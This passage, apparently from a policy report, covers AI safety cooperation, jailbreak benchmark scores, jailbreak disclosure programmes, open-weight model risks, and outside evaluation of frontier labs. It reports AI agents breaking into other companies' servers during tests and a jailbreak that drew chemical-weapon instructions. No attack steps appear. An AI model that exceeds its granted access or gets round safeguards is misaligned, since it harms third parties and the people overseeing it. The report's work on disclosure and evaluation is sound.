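The two countries also distrust each other's companies. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies alleged that the companies used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

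Alibaba was one of the six. Two months earlier, an Alibaba employee had been listed alongside employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as a contributor to the Consensus. The dispute shows a practical limit to mutual interest. Any output a company shares with outsiders, even for safety research, could become training data for a competitor, so companies that fear copying have a reason to share less.

Less than three weeks after the accusation, however, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Incident reporting is one of the areas where the Consensus predicts that rivals will cooperate. The agreement supports the document's argument, but it doesn't show that the document influenced either government.

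On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact is intended to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

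Disclosure and independent checks would supply some of the accountability that the Consensus finds missing. But the compact is still a proposal, and the US has rejected the idea of a global framework. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If the negotiations stall, waiting for them could delay rules that Britain could make alone.

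## Outside access to models and shared safety tools

The independent checks that Burnham wants would depend on how much of a model outsiders can examine. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that some closed services withhold even the probability scores behind an output. Evaluators need these scores for certain standard measures of accuracy. Researchers who download an open-weight model can see those scores and the rest of its internals. They can also keep one fixed version, so their results don't change when a developer updates its service.

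### What a university team could measure

In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues published tests of seven models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2*. Five answer questions about text and images, and the other two generate images. The lead author, Xingjun Ma, designed the 2025 survey, and most of the team works at Fudan.

The text tests covered standard safety benchmarks, known jailbreaks, questions in 18 languages, and compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model.

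| Model | Benchmarks | Jailbreaks | 18 languages | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

Every model scored at least 20 points lower against jailbreaks than on the benchmarks, and Doubao scored 51 points lower. This supports the survey's claim that a model can do well on fixed public questions without being robust to attack. The pattern is weaker for questions with images. Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that all models got substantially worse under attack, but GPT-5.2's score rose from 92.1 to 97.2 and Grok's rose slightly. Of the two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro dropped from 60 to 54 points and ByteDance's Seedream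 4.5 from 48 to 20.

The text describes Grok as last or near-last on everything, but its jailbreak score is the second highest. Grok's language and compliance scores are also identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. The team used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to remove easy questions from three of the five benchmarks, and another to judge most of the answers. Qwen3-VL belongs to the same family, so this could have biased its scores in either direction. The filter would leave questions that Qwen models find difficult, but a related judge might be lenient.

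The larger problem is that the tests show each service's outputs but not what caused them. Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2's safety constraints are "internalized at a semantic and reasoning level" and don't depend on simple filters. Their results can't establish this because they tested each service with any filters in place. The survey's safety API was meant to solve this problem. Alibaba publishes Qwen3-VL's weights, so researchers could examine that model's internals to investigate its failures, but they can't do the same for GPT-5.2.

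Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, have since replaced those in the table. The scores are now more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to which product is safest.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Researchers who get past a model's safeguards have few ways to report it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researcher applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement if accepted, and submits the finding. The company grades it by criteria the researcher can't see. The researcher can't publish without the company's consent, and at Anthropic this applies even after the company has fixed the problem.

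Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and warn other developers, but the channel doesn't pay for submissions. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly got access to the model suspended within days of its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains the difference between the two channels better than the severity of the risk does.

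Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which don't let researchers explain how a jailbreak works. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

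Companies have a good reason to want silence at first, because early publication would give attackers the jailbreak, but that reason doesn't justify a permanent ban. A permanent ban also leaves researchers unsure whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits adds to the problem, since a written record of a known flaw could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they don't show that this fear caused any particular company to ignore a report.

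Under the proposal, developers would let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. Developers would also publish their grading criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert, accept reports all year round and share jailbreak data with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would check and grade each report, alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and withhold the finding for a limited period while developers fixed the flaw. It would then help the researcher publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. The CERT Coordination Center, based at a software engineering institute in the US, has coordinated fixes for ordinary software in a similar way since 1988.

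Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how this work is organised. But others had reached similar conclusions. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) presented a standard report form, legal wording to protect good-faith research, and plans for bounties and a central coordinating body. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into the CERT centre's process. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that reporting a flaw to one developer currently does nothing to speed up reporting it to another. The tool could fix that, but developers still have to choose to act on the reports.

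### The dispute over open weights

Holding a finding back until there is a fix works best when the developer can update every copy of the model. Developers can't do this for an open-weight model, because users can keep old copies indefinitely and retrain them to remove the safeguards.

More than 45 people discussed the case for releasing weights anyway in depth at the Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024, just before the Network's launch there. François and colleagues report the participants' view that openness lets outsiders look for flaws independently and lets communities adapt safeguards to their own languages and cultures. Their examples include Gemma Scope, a set of tools Google released for breaking down the internal activity of its open Gemma 2 model into parts that people can interpret. They also compare open models to open-source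 tools for testing computer security. Attackers can use those tools too, but staff at the US cybersecurity agency wrote that security specialists generally think defenders gain more.

The contributors included employees of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which release or host open models, so their agreement is less surprising than it would be from a more sceptical group. They do acknowledge serious gaps. Developers who use open models often have to assemble their own filters from tools that don't work well together, while closed services usually have some filters built in. There are few tests in languages other than English, and defences against prompt injection are limited.

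The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that is right, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could appear in a freely downloadable one within a year, and no company could then monitor its use or close an attacker's account. The comparison with security tools is weakest here, because defenders can often patch software once they know about a flaw, but there is no equivalent fix for a population exposed to a biological weapon.

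The contributors accept that open models have unique benefits for research, but link them to many incidents of misuse. They want developers to find out before release what a model could do if somebody retrained it for harm. They want better filtering of training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove, and ways to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge so that an attacker can't easily teach it again. They also call for research on tracing modified models as they circulate and on helping society withstand misuse.

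Developers could reduce part of the disagreement, without settling whether to release weights, by giving outside researchers much deeper access to closed models. This would provide much of the scrutiny that the Columbia participants value. Local adaptation is harder to replace because it requires controlling the model as well as inspecting it.

### Shared tools and a proposed exchange

Researchers can already use several open-source testing programs. Nvidia's Garak scans language models for vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems. Both companies contributed them to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which launched on 27 July 2026 and had more than 120 members eight days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Uber contributed a system that reconstructs the chain of events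 behind an agent's actions. The company runs this system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

These contributions partly meet the survey's call for open platforms, but many of them help companies protect their own agents, and few would help a researcher compare defences. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, questioned how anyone would validate code that relies largely on volunteers.

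The Alliance's more ambitious idea is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Alliance members published a draft on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a confidential way to learn from security incidents and near misses. SAFE is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety.

If a member's agent broke into another company's server during a test, the member would preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, tool use and permissions, and tell the other company as soon as possible. It would send a confidential report to the exchange within four business days. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Customers whose data had credibly been exposed would be notified within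 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The member would have to report the break-in even if everyone had believed the server was part of a simulation.

The exchange would look for recurring failures in reports from different companies, then recommend controls and perhaps publish reusable tests. The public would see the preliminary accounts and the recommendations, but not the confidential reports. Independent researchers could take part, and government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers".

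Axios points out that companies would get no formal legal protection for what they disclosed. An Nvidia executive said there had been very little pushback, but the companies that matter most, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had not joined the Alliance by 4 August. It had formed days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards. In September the Alliance was still inviting comments on the draft through its web page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, and the exchange doesn't appear to have started work since.

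### Access on the company's terms

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had some of the deepest access of any outside group. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from agents they use internally. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

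Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside access, because a careful reader of the public version would have formed too favourable a view.

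The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic had announced broader terms on 15 October. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up its veto over their risk analysis. It kept the right to redact confidential information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster.

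METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR knew much more than it had in October, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust.

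Contact with METR became part of a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three researchers. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October. A week later, OpenAI defended firing Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

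The three gave a very different account. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

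OpenAI has not explained exactly what the three dismissed employees did wrong, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides, since companies have secrets to protect and evaluators can learn little from employees who are afraid to talk.

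The White House has meanwhile pushed companies to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know those standards. METR's experience suggests that the auditors' value will depend heavily on what they can see and publish.

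University researchers have no guaranteed place in any of these arrangements. Companies have understandable reasons to restrict deep access to a few people they have vetted, but this lets them choose who examines them. A university team can study open-weight models freely, apply to a bounty programme and accept its secrecy, or test a closed model as a customer. The Network advises third-party evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, but a team testing as a customer may have no way of knowing.
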